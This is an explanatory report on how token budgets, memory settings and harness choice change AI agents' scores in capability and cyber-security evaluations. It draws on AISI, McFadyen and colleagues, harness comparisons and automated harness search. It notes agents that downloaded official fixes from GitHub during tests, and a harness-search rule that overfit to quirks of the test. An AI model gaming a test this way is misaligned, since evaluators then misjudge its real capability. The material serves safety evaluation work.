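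An evaluator can check for both problems before trying a new harness by counting how many runs fill the window and looking at what the harness removes between calls. These checks roughly predict whether better memory management will help, but Lewis found one exception. On FeatureBench, a benchmark in which agents add features to existing programs, the average share of required tests passed rose from 23.9% to 30.7% in the widest window, even though almost no runs came near the limit. The number of fully solved tasks stayed at five out of 183.

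## Raising the token budget in the UK AI Security Institute's tests

An operator can change an agent's token budget by editing one number in the harness. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measured how raising that number affects test scores. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March, describes experiments it ran with the security company Irregular on private cybersecurity tasks. AISI let each attempt run to 50 million tokens. The agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after using more than 10 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as failures.

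These totals include the text that the harness resends at every step, so 50 million tokens is less than it sounds. An attempt cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60, which almost any attacker could afford.

### What an agent does with more tokens

Some tasks take more steps than a small token budget allows. A larger budget also lets an agent recover from mistakes, because it can spend half its tokens on a wrong idea and still have enough left to try another. If the agent can find out that an answer is wrong, it can also use the extra tokens to make more attempts.

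Older models made little use of these opportunities. According to AISI, many of them soon lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from a failure, so a longer run mostly raised the cost without improving the result. The models that AISI and Irregular tested from November 2025 onwards performed better as their budgets grew, even at 10 to 50 times what evaluators typically allowed.

The benefit of a larger budget also depends on the memory settings. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens to the history and the context window holds 200,000. The window fills after 100 steps, and because the model rereads the history at each step, it has read about 10 million tokens by then. Without compaction or a similar method, the agent has to stop there, so raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens doesn't help. AISI used compaction in its tests, so its results reflect the combined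 effect of a large budget and a suitable memory setting.

### Results on seven benchmarks

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) extended the work beyond cybersecurity in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested six models on five benchmarks, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, all released between May 2025 and March 2026. They also reused AISI's results from two cyber benchmarks, which brought the total to twelve models. Every model worked in the same plain harness, with no techniques designed for a particular benchmark.

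Each model ran ten times on each task in the five main benchmarks and could submit up to 999 answers per run. In five of the runs, the harness reported whether each answer was correct (or, for health questions, how many points it had earned). In the other five, the harness confirmed only that the answer had been saved. A separate model ended any run in which the agent kept submitting the same answer.

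McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was correct, even if the agent later replaced it with a wrong one. This is reasonable when the user can check answers, as an attacker often can by trying them, but generous when nobody can tell which answer was correct. When they counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks.

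The table shows how much the average score rose between the top of the usual budget range and the largest budget tested. The last column gives the average gain per doubling of the budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Gain in points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
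| TerminalBench (command-line jobs) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (hard health questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that raising the budgets above their usual levels would do little to improve scores on the two software benchmarks. That seems right for SWE-Bench Pro, but the TerminalBench budget rose by only a factor of 1.4, and all six models were still improving when it ran out. The size of the gain also depends heavily on the starting budget. AISI's July summary, *More compute, more capability*, reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens.

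The 11.7-point gain on FrontierMath is uncertain. The test had only twelve problems, so the gain amounts to about one and a half problems, and it varied widely between models.

The clearest case of a larger budget barely helping is HealthBench, where all six models' scores levelled off within 16,000 tokens and a budget more than 600 times larger added almost nothing. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program, and a model answering a health question has no program to run. McFadyen and colleagues add that the models may have lacked the medical knowledge, or that the AI grader or the harness may have hidden an improvement.

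The way the agent uses its tokens also matters. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same total budget among ten separate runs, the share of health questions with at least one above-median answer rose from 50% to 78%. A patient wouldn't know which of the ten answers to trust, so this is of little practical use without a good way to choose. On FrontierMath, where a program can check the answer, splitting the budget added less than three points, and the newest models did slightly worse with a split budget.

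Most failed runs on the five benchmarks didn't use up their token budgets. On every benchmark except TerminalBench, more than 90% of failed runs ended because the agent was repeating itself. An even larger budget would have done little for those runs, but a control rule that pushed the agent towards a new approach might have helped.

An agent that runs out of tokens won't necessarily do better with more. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model regularly hit its token limit on Cybench, a public set of cyber tasks, but gained almost nothing from a substantially larger budget.

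### Why a cap stops the longest tasks first

To find out how many tokens a task requires, AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens, across all agents, on each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks. The software tasks came from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. AISI then compared the token counts with the time a skilled person needs for each task. The relationship was roughly a power law, tokens ∝ timeᵏ, with k between about 0.7 and 1. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore requires about five to ten times as many tokens from an agent.

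A token cap that is ample for a ten-minute task can stop an agent partway through a ten-hour one. AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small company's network, would take an expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. With a cap of 10 million, every model would have failed, and the failures would have looked like a limit of the models rather than of the budget.

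Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* distinguishes two reasons agents now use so many tokens. They may be using more on the same task, or taking on bigger tasks that need more. AISI's power law mainly concerns the bigger tasks. The data scatter widely around it, and better models can do better than it predicts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the suite's longest tasks, each estimated at eight hours or more, on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time within that limit and the sixth every time without the limit.

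### The effect on time horizons

AISI summarises these results as an 80% time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes 80% of the time, with length again measured by the time a skilled person would need. AISI estimated that the horizon for the best models rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. If tokens were the agents' only limit, and tasks needed tokens in proportion to their length, a budget 20 times larger would have raised the horizon to about 40 hours. The smaller rise suggests that the agents also had other limits.

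Newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones, so the larger budget also made progress look faster. For models released over the previous year, AISI's fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder reported that the time horizon doubled every 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and every 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. A horizon that doubles every 80 days grows about 24-fold in a year, and one that doubles every 50 days grows nearly 160-fold.

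The direction of this effect is well supported, but the figures are rough. In May the longest task in the suite took an estimated 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is probably longer than any task the agents attempted. AISI also wrote in May that without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates were too high to calculate time horizons. The July estimates rely on a statistical method that limits extreme values, and only six tasks in the May suite lasted eight hours or more.

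AISI had deliberately kept the cap low so that models from different years could be compared and the newest ones wouldn't solve nearly everything. That suits tracking a trend, but someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know what it can do with the budget an attacker would buy. The AI researcher Noam Brown similarly calls for companies to publish curves of performance against computing power and to account for realistic high spending in their safety frameworks in his 2026 talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*.

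### Forecasting a score from the curve

In its March tests, AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points to the success rate. This is a log-linear relation:

score = a + b log₂(tokens)

Here b is the number of points gained per doubling, and a sets the height of the line. Suppose an agent scores 30% with 2.5 million tokens and gains 4 points per doubling. A budget of 50 million is 20 times as large, which is log₂(20) ≈ 4.3 doublings, so the score should rise by about 17 points, to about 47%.

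| Token budget | Doublings | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 0 | 30% |
| 5 million | 1 | 34% |
| 10 million | 2 | 38% |
| 20 million | 3 | 42% |
| 50 million | 4.3 | 47% |

Another 17 points would require another twentyfold increase, to a billion tokens. AISI gives a steeper hypothetical case, in which a model scores 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of 5.4 points per doubling. A rise from 5% to 30% could take a model from well below a danger threshold to above it.

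The straight line is a little surprising, because the chance of solving any single task follows an S-shaped curve, as Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*. The chance stays near zero until the agent has used roughly as many tokens as the task requires, then climbs over a fairly narrow range of budgets. If a test has 100 tasks and each doubling of the budget makes four more of them solvable, the overall score rises by about four points per doubling. The line stays straight only as long as each doubling adds about the same number of tasks.

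This makes a budget increase much easier to forecast than a new tool. An evaluator can test several smaller budgets and extrapolate from the scores. The harness can also record how many tokens the agent had used when it solved each task, so one set of long runs gives the score at every lower budget too. An edit tool has no intermediate values to test, and Grok Code Fast 1's scores with patches gave no indication that switching to hashline would raise them by 62 points.

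Reading the whole curve from a single set of runs could be misleading, because an agent may work differently if it knows its budget (METR, 2026). An agent told that it has 1 million tokens might hurry and solve more tasks by that point than an agent that expects to have 50 million. METR says it is unclear how large this effect is in practice.

### Where the forecast fails

The score can't pass 100%, and often it levels off much earlier. A line fitted to scores on the health questions at budgets below 16,000 tokens would have predicted gains that didn't occur. On "The Last Ones", Claude Sonnet 4.5's score levelled off because the remaining steps seemed too hard for it, and Mythos Preview's did because it had already completed most of the steps.

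The assumed shape of the curve may also be wrong. Suppose an agent scores 10% with 1 million tokens and 14% with 2 million. With 20 million, it will score 27% if each doubling of the budget adds 4 points, but 43% if each doubling multiplies the score by 1.4, as it would under a power law. Two measurements can't distinguish these patterns. METR lists both as common and warns that there may be no consistent relationship at all.

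Small samples make the prediction imprecise even when the line really is straight. If five of 100 independent runs succeed between 1.25 and 2.5 million tokens, the best estimate is a gain of 5 points per doubling, which predicts a further 22 points by 50 million. But the 95% interval for five successes in 100 runs is about 1.6% to 11.3%, so the predicted gain could be anywhere from 7 to 49 points. Repeated runs of the same task aren't independent, which makes the real uncertainty larger. AISI says its samples were large enough to show the effect of the budget but too small to give precise success rates.

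One model's curve is also a poor guide to the next model's. On AISI's cyber tasks, McFadyen and colleagues found that the gain from extra tokens was steeper in almost every successive model. Newer models solved harder tasks, were more reliable, and often used fewer tokens. Tillman (2026) offers a possible reason in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*. The earliest reasoning models probably improved only up to the length of work they had done in training, whereas some recent ones keep improving well past it. Outsiders can't check this directly, because companies don't publish how much computing power they use for each training task.

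The sharpest break in the trend came in December 2026, when AISI published results for Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. This simulated network has stronger defences than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted way in. AISI tested three models with their safeguards turned off. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. Because Sol never succeeded, evaluators had no trend to extrapolate from its results.

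### The search for a minimum informative budget

AISI now plans to find a "minimum informative budget" for its tests by raising the token budget and checking whether the model can still solve harder tasks. If it can, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Once extra tokens no longer let the model solve more tasks, a low score is better evidence of a limit in the model, at least with that harness.

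AISI hasn't published a fixed rule for when to stop raising the budget, but McFadyen and colleagues used a threshold that could serve as one. They treated a curve as nearly flat if, at the end of the tested range, it was rising by less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens. The agent in the worked example gains about 13 points per tenfold increase, far above this limit. On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, all ten models were still above the limit at 50 million tokens. The minimum informative budget for those tasks must therefore be larger than that, and each new model may raise it again.

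A flat curve can also mislead, because an agent that keeps repeating an answer will stop improving at any budget but might improve again with a different harness. AISI's plan addresses only one harness setting, the token budget, so evaluators still have to search separately for better prompts and tools.

At $10 per run, five attempts at each of 100 tasks cost about $5,000, which is too little to justify a government or a large AI company stopping at 2.5 million tokens. There is more reason to limit tokens on harder tests. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, some now need hundreds of millions of tokens, and evaluators have less time to run them because companies release models so quickly.

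AISI is therefore looking for ways to learn more from shorter runs. Jorgensen and colleagues could tell successive generations of models apart using 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens, whereas the full evaluation took five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run. Ranking models is easier than predicting how well one will do with 50 million tokens, though, and the researchers found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve.

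AISI has also released a program called optstop, which stops repeating a test once its estimate of the success rate is precise enough. In trials on public benchmarks such as mathematics questions, it eliminated between 57% and 97% of the planned runs. It requires more data when the success rate appears to be below 1%, because a single rare success may be what a safety test is meant to detect. Optstop reduces the number of runs but not their length, so an agent that needs 30 million tokens to finish a task still needs that budget in each run.

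## Swapping the whole harness while keeping the model

Many people who build on a model pick a complete harness, such as Claude Code or OpenCode, and use it roughly as it comes instead of tuning it one setting at a time. In 2026 several research groups measured how much this choice matters by running the same model on the same tasks in different harnesses. Some found gaps of more than 20 points, while others found no reliable difference.

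### Three studies with large gaps

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models in three harnesses on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that requires web research and reading files. Starace preregistered the study, recording the hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. In the simplest harness, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls. In the planner-actor-rater harness, the same model plans the work, does it and reviews it in separate roles. In the planner-executor harness, the model writes a complete plan before it uses any tools.

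On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner-actor-rater harness, a gap of 28 points. These scores exclude runs affected by a software fault in the connection to Anthropic's web tool, most of which used the two planning harnesses. If those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. ReAct had a web browser instead of a search tool and lacked a text editor, so the gap doesn't come from control logic alone.

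*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 work tasks, such as cleaning sales data, and gave partial credit for unfinished work. The best harness beat the worst by 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the models. For Qwen3.8-27B, a small open-weight model, the gap was 39.2 points.

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested seven general-purpose harnesses, including OpenClaw, which many people use as a personal assistant, on 350 real bug reports covering eight groups of programming languages. With the model held fixed, the gap between harnesses was 24.3 points for Qwen 3.6-flash and about 10 points for each of the other two models.

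### Three studies with small gaps

AI companies tune their harnesses to their own models, and many programmers assume this helps. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's harnesses with deepagents, an open-source harness that works with any company's models. It used 80 tasks from a private suite, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% of the tasks in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in deepagents. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in deepagents.

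*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, Shandong University, 2026) compares three harnesses of very different complexity. Claude Code sends the model about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions at every step, while mini-SWE-agent sends about 800 and offers only the command line as a tool. OpenCode falls in between. On 445 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent scored at most 2.0 points apart on each of four models, though OpenCode trailed both by 8 to 9 points on one of them.

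Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. Scores differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses. Dickson (2026), in *A coding agent’s harness can triple its cost*, describes a similar result from Berkeley researchers, who tested seven models in three harnesses and found that pass rates differed by only a few points.

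| Study | Tasks | Models | Harnesses per model | Runs of each pairing | Best minus worst, in points | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starace | 139 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 to 28 | 6 to 22 for Opus's 14-point gap |
| Yao and colleagues | 274 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 5.0 to 39.2 | No reruns |
| Zheng and colleagues | 350 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 10.2 to 24.3 | Averages given without intervals |
| Arjmandi | 80 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.25 for both | −10.0 to +7.5 (Opus), −4.4 to +6.9 (GPT-5.5) |
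| Liu and Han, larger task set | 445 | 4 | 3 | 1 or 2 | About 2 to 9 | 6.1 to 12.3 for the largest gap (90%) |
| Vats and Golev | 50 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 to 8 | 0 to 18 for the largest gap |

The intervals are at the 95% level except where marked.

### How much a score moves when nothing changes

An agent doesn't always solve the same tasks, because the model's output is partly random. Liu and Han therefore reran their agents without changing anything. On the 45 hardest tasks, a rerun changed a median of 13% of outcomes from pass to fail or the reverse. Swapping the harness also changed 13%, while swapping the model changed 26%.

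These changes tend to cancel out, but often don't when there are few tasks. If six of 45 outcomes change and each is equally likely to go either way, at least five will go the same way about 22% of the time, producing a gap of 9 points or more between two equally good harnesses. Liu and Han calculate that a 45-task test would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time.

A larger test can also mislead if each agent runs only once. When Liu and Han first ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 445 tasks, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other. In a second round, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both rounds combined, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

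Adding harnesses to a comparison can widen the gap between the best and worst scores but never narrow it. If seven equally good harnesses each get one run, and chance gives their scores a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best will beat the worst by about 4 points on average. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which reruns on SWE-bench Verified varied by at least that much. If Harness-Bench is similarly noisy, chance could explain most of its 5-point gaps, but not the 39-point one.

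### Weak harnesses and bad pairings

In the studies with large gaps, much of the gap comes from one or two weak harnesses. Nanobot, a lightweight harness, came last with six of the ten models in Harness-Bench. Leaving it out roughly halves the gap for five of those six, including GPT-5.6 Sol, whose gap falls from 6.6 to 3.3 points. In Claw-SWE-Bench, the GenericAgent harness came last with all three models. Leaving out GenericAgent and a modified version of it reduces the 24.3-point gap to 10.3 points, and the other two gaps to 4.4 and 5.6. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that a MiniMax model scored 18.0 points higher in OpenCode than in deepagents, but the two best harnesses were only 1.3 points apart when averaged over four models.

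A harness can also score poorly because the experimenters connected it to the test badly. Zheng and colleagues first had OpenClaw's model write its patches as text, and it solved 19.3% of the tasks. Of those submissions, 69.1% couldn't be applied, the same problem Bölük found with Grok Code Fast 1. When Zheng and colleagues let the model edit the files and had their own program extract the changes, it solved 71.2%.

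Other failures appear only with particular combinations of model and harness. Qwen3.8-27B scored 25.9 in Goose, the harness that did best of the seven with two other models. Yao and colleagues found that Qwen kept trying to call a file-reading tool that Goose doesn't have, while other models read the files through the command line. These failed calls occurred in 33 of the 261 Qwen tasks they inspected, so they can explain at most about 13 points of the 39-point gap. In other runs, Qwen worked out what to do but kept reconsidering the details and never wrote the files.

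OpenCode was the best harness for Qwen3.8-27B in Harness-Bench and the worst in Liu and Han's tests. Liu and Han traced part of OpenCode's poor performance to a limit on the length of each response. When a response reached the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode didn't. Thirty-four of OpenCode's runs ended this way, and 33 of them failed. Harness-Bench set the limit to the highest value each model allows, which may be why OpenCode did so much better there.

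### Tasks that leave room for a better harness

Fixing a bug in a repository mainly takes reading files, editing them and running tests, and an agent can do all of this from a command line. When Liu and Han removed only the editing tools or only the command line from Claude Code, the number of the 45 hardest tasks that Claude Opus 5 solved changed by at most one. A better harness helps little if the model can already work around what is missing.

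Changing the harness matters more on some tasks than on others. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) compares an experimental harness with mini-SWE-agent, using GPT-5.4 in both. On the bug reports of SWE-bench Lite, each harness solved some tasks that the other missed, 16 for one and 13 for the other. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench, mini-SWE-agent solved nine that the experimental harness missed, while the experimental harness solved only one that mini-SWE-agent missed.

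Liu and Han also tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 400 spreadsheet tasks and ruled out a gap of more than 2 points between any two harnesses, so the difference isn't simply between coding and other tasks.

Access to the answers can also create a false harness effect. In Liu and Han's early runs, the agents could use the web, and in 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts they downloaded the official fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off web access. If one harness had offered web search and another hadn't, the comparison would partly have measured which agent could look up the solution.

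### Similar scores at different costs

Harnesses with similar scores can differ a lot in cost. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Liu and Han paid three to four times as much per attempt in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in score. With Claude Opus 5.5 on the same tasks, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more than the cheapest. The harness with the shortest instructions isn't always the cheapest. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps per task in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code, and the cost of the growing history cancelled out what mini-SWE-agent's shorter instructions saved.

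Vats and Golev report a much larger difference, with OpenCode using about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. This is probably largely a counting error. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose's reported total works out to about 13,500 tokens per attempt over 18 turns, or 750 per turn. The instructions and task description alone would normally take more than that, and the harness has to resend them every turn. Vats and Golev mention differences in token accounting as a possible cause. In Harness-Bench, OpenCode used only a third more tokens per task than Goose.

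In the first version of the paper, Arjmandi made a mistake of this kind by counting some of deepagents' stored text twice. In the corrected version, deepagents costs 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's harness with Opus 4.8. Because some records are missing, it is uncertain which harness's actual bill was higher.

Cost matters for safety because a cheaper harness lets an attacker make more attempts. If a rerun changes the outcome of 13% of tasks, about half of those changes will be from failure to success, so two runs together solve about 6.5 percentage points more of the tasks than one run, provided the attacker can tell which answer is right. Using a different harness for the second attempt would add about the same amount, since a harness swap changes as many outcomes as a rerun.

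### Opposite effects behind a small average

Arjmandi's 80 tasks included 61 repairs to companies' private programs and 19 problems from programming contests. The difference of −1.25 points for Opus 4.8 combines two much larger ones:

| Tasks | Anthropic's harness | deepagents | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61 repository tasks | 37.7% | 46.7% | −9.0 | −17.2 to −0.8 |
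| 19 contest tasks | 84.2% | 60.5% | +23.7 | +2.6 to +44.7 |
| All 80 | 48.8% | 50.0% | −1.25 | −10.0 to +7.5 |

The overall figure is the average of the two differences, weighted by the number of tasks of each type: (61 × −9.0 + 19 × 23.7) / 80 ≈ −1.2. With equal numbers of each type, Anthropic's harness would have been about 7 points ahead. The near-zero result therefore depends on the mix of tasks as well as the harnesses.

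Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, and other splits were possible. When Arjmandi shuffled the "repository" and "contest" labels at random, a contrast this large was rare (p = 0.003), but the test doesn't account for that choice. The contest gap also depends on nine of 38 runs. Arjmandi predicted in the original plan that the effect might depend on the type of task, which makes the pattern more believable, but confirming it would take a new experiment. The GPT-5.5 results can't confirm it, because that model solved every contest task in both harnesses.

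If the pattern is real, an attacker could use each harness for the tasks it suits. Opus 4.8 would then solve about 55.6% of the 80 tasks, 5.6 points more than with deepagents alone. This estimate is somewhat optimistic because it uses the same results to choose the better harness and to calculate the score. Still, an evaluator who looked only at the overall scores would conclude that having both harnesses offered no benefit.

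### Whether stronger models depend less on their harness

Several results suggest that changing the harness affects stronger models less. In Harness-Bench, models with higher average scores varied less from one harness to another, with a rank correlation of −0.76 across the ten models. Liu and Han's results on SWE-bench Verified look similar, with the largest gap between any two harnesses being 4.7 points for one Qwen model and 9.2 for the other, but only about 2 points for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and for Claude Opus 5.5. Starace cites a much larger gap on the same benchmark for an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 33% with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation.

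Part of this narrowing is a ceiling effect. Opus 5.5 solved 93% to 95% of the tasks, so no harness could have added much. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved about 83% and had more room to improve, which suggests the ceiling isn't the whole explanation. But the older gap came from deliberately weak and strong elicitation, while Liu and Han compared finished products, so comparing the two results doesn't reliably show change over time.

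*Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026), a blog post, analyses the software company Ramp's tests of 13 models, each run in its usual harness and in a generic one with only a command line. GPT-6 Luna lost 9.8 points in the generic harness, Claude Fable 5.2 lost 0.4 and Opus 5.5 gained 3.4. Models with higher scores on a general intelligence index tended to lose less, but the trend was borderline significant (p = 0.051) and explained only 30% of the variation. GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder have almost the same index score, yet one lost 9.8 points and the other 0.8.

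The results contradicted Starace's prediction that the strongest models would be the least sensitive to the harness. The gap between harnesses shrank on GAIA's easier questions, from 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7, but on the harder questions it was 26, 22 and 28 points respectively. GPT-6 Astra is another counterexample. It was far stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol but still gained 36 points on ARC-AGI-3 from better memory features at its highest reasoning effort.

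These findings fit together if the harness matters most near the limit of what a model can do. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) similarly argues that extra structure mostly makes up for a weak model's gaps on short tasks, but on long ones, planning and tracking progress let a strong model solve problems it couldn't finish alone. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) adds that detailed instructions tend to become unnecessary as models improve, but a task longer than the context window will always need some harness.

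If this is right, the narrowing on SWE-bench is a poor guide for safety evaluators, because they need tests that the newest models can't easily pass, and a better harness is most likely to help on those tests. Average scores can also hide how much the harness still matters. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score in Harness-Bench, and its scores varied little between harnesses, but the share of tasks it fully completed ranged from 23.0% in Claude Code to 32.1% in Hermes. Full completion is the relevant measure for an attack that works only if every part of it works.

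### What an evaluator can infer from a null result

Failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. Arjmandi's interval for Opus 4.8 is compatible with Anthropic's harness being anywhere from 10 points worse to 7.5 points better, and the paper says that it doesn't establish equivalence. Liu and Han's result for Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent is stronger because their 90% intervals exclude a difference of more than 5 points in either direction for all four models. An evaluator with a 10-point safety margin could reasonably conclude that switching between those two harnesses, with those models and similar tasks, would change the score by less than the margin.

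That conclusion doesn't extend to other kinds of work. Only six of Vats and Golev's 50 tasks concerned security. Across two models, each harness made twelve attempts at these six tasks and succeeded once or twice, which is far too little data to show whether the harness matters for hacking. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a set of cybersecurity tasks, provides some evidence that it does. Agents using the OpenHands harness cost more and succeeded less often than agents in other harnesses, because OpenHands loads whole files and fills the context window sooner.

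Rare successes are even harder to rule out. If an agent fails 50 independent attempts in each of two harnesses, both score zero, but the true success rate in either one could still be almost 6%. Arjmandi also stopped every run after 20 minutes. With Opus 4.8, deepagents reached that limit in 32 of 160 runs, while Anthropic's harness reached it once, so deepagents might have pulled ahead with more time.

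One harness is often enough to rank models. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) compares 25 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and finds a correlation of 0.95 between their results in one fixed harness and estimates of their ability across many harnesses. But a correlation doesn't measure how high the scores are. If a better harness raised every model's score by 20 points, the ranking would stay the same, but several models might cross a danger threshold.

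When very different harnesses produce the same score, the model is more likely to be the limiting factor. But the harnesses may also all lack the same useful tool, or all be general products that nobody has adapted to the task. In *SpatialBench* (2025), a benchmark of biological data analysis, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 38.4% in a basic harness and 48.1% in Claude Code. It scored 61.7% in a third harness, Latch, so an evaluator who tested only the first two would have missed another 13.6 points.

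## Automated search for better harnesses

An evaluator who wants to know how well a model could do in its best harness can't write and test dozens of candidates by hand. Since early 2026, researchers have given this job to coding agents, which read the records of past runs, rewrite the harness, test it and try again. Researchers often report large gains from these searches. Several follow-up studies have found that much of the gain comes from quirks of the test or from extra computation, and that the rest doesn't always carry over to new tasks.

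### How Meta-Harness works

Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, describe a search system that several later studies have used. The model that does the tasks never changes. A separate coding agent, the proposer, writes harnesses for it. Lee and colleagues used Claude Code with Opus 4.6 as the proposer. The system keeps a folder for each harness it has tried, containing the code, the score and the transcripts of the test runs. Each round has five steps:

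1. The proposer looks through the folders for signs of why earlier harnesses failed.
2. It writes one or more new harnesses, often by modifying one that did well.
3. A short program checks that each new harness runs at all.
4. Another program tests the working ones on a fixed group of tasks, the search set.
5. The system saves the code, scores and transcripts in new folders, and the next round begins.

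A typical search tests about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds and takes a few hours. Ideally, researchers then test the highest-scoring harness on tasks not used in the search. If all 60 harnesses were equally good and chance gave their scores a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score on the search tasks would be about 7 points too high.

The transcripts seem essential. On a text-classification problem, the median harness scored 34.6% when the proposer had only code and scores, 34.9% when it also had summaries of the runs, and 50.0% when it had the full transcripts.

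Lee and colleagues describe one search on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2. The starting harness scored 64.4%. In each of the first two rounds, the proposer fixed a plausible bug but also added a prompt telling the agent to clean up after itself, and the score fell to 58.9% and then 57.8%. The proposer attributed both drops to the prompt, inferring that agents were deleting things they still needed. It removed the prompt and kept the bug fixes, and the score rose to 63.3%. Three more changes to the prompt and control logic also lowered the score. In the seventh round, the proposer left the prompt and control logic unchanged and added a single command that runs before the model's first step and lists the available files, programming languages and memory. This produced the best harness of the search, probably because the agent needed fewer steps to explore its environment.

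The final harness scored 76.4% with Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7% for the hand-built harness the search started from. That difference is about one and a half tasks, and Lee and colleagues used the same 89 tasks for the search and the final test, so it is weak evidence of a better harness. Their mathematics experiment is more convincing. A harness that looks up similar solved problems raised the scores of five models by an average of 4.7 points on 200 new olympiad-level problems, and four of those models were not used in the search. However, an ordinary keyword search of the same collection raised scores by 3.4 points.

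### Splitting a gain into three parts

In October 2026 Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, published a method for working out where a gain on the search set comes from. Let S(H) be the score of harness H, with H₀ the starting harness and H₁ the one that the search selects. The method adds two more harnesses for comparison. H₀′ is the starting harness with as much computation as H₁ uses, for example through extra attempts. H₁′ is the new harness with its shortcuts switched off, where a shortcut is a rule that exploits some pattern peculiar to the test. The gain then splits into three differences:

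- Extra computation: T = S(H₀′) − S(H₀)
- Overfitting: O = S(H₁) − S(H₁′)
- Remainder: G = S(H₁′) − S(H₀′)

The three parts add up to the total gain, S(H₁) − S(H₀). An AI agent does most of the analysis, and a person reviews how it matched the computation and which rules it treated as shortcuts.

In one of their cases, Meta-Harness raised the score of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, by 27.1 points (13 tasks) on 48 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The new harness warned the model whenever its patch exceeded size limits, such as 12 added lines, that the proposer had derived from the search tasks. Correct fixes in those tasks tended to be short, but a longer fix may be right elsewhere. The new harness also made 1.44 times as many model calls as the starting harness, so Ding and colleagues gave the starting harness three attempts per task instead of two to match the extra calls.

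| Part of the gain | Share | Points | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting (the patch-size rule) | 23% | 6.3 | 3 |
| Extra computation (the third attempt) | 23% | 6.3 | 3 |
| Remainder | 54% | 14.6 | 7 |
| Whole gain | 100% | 27.1 | 13 |

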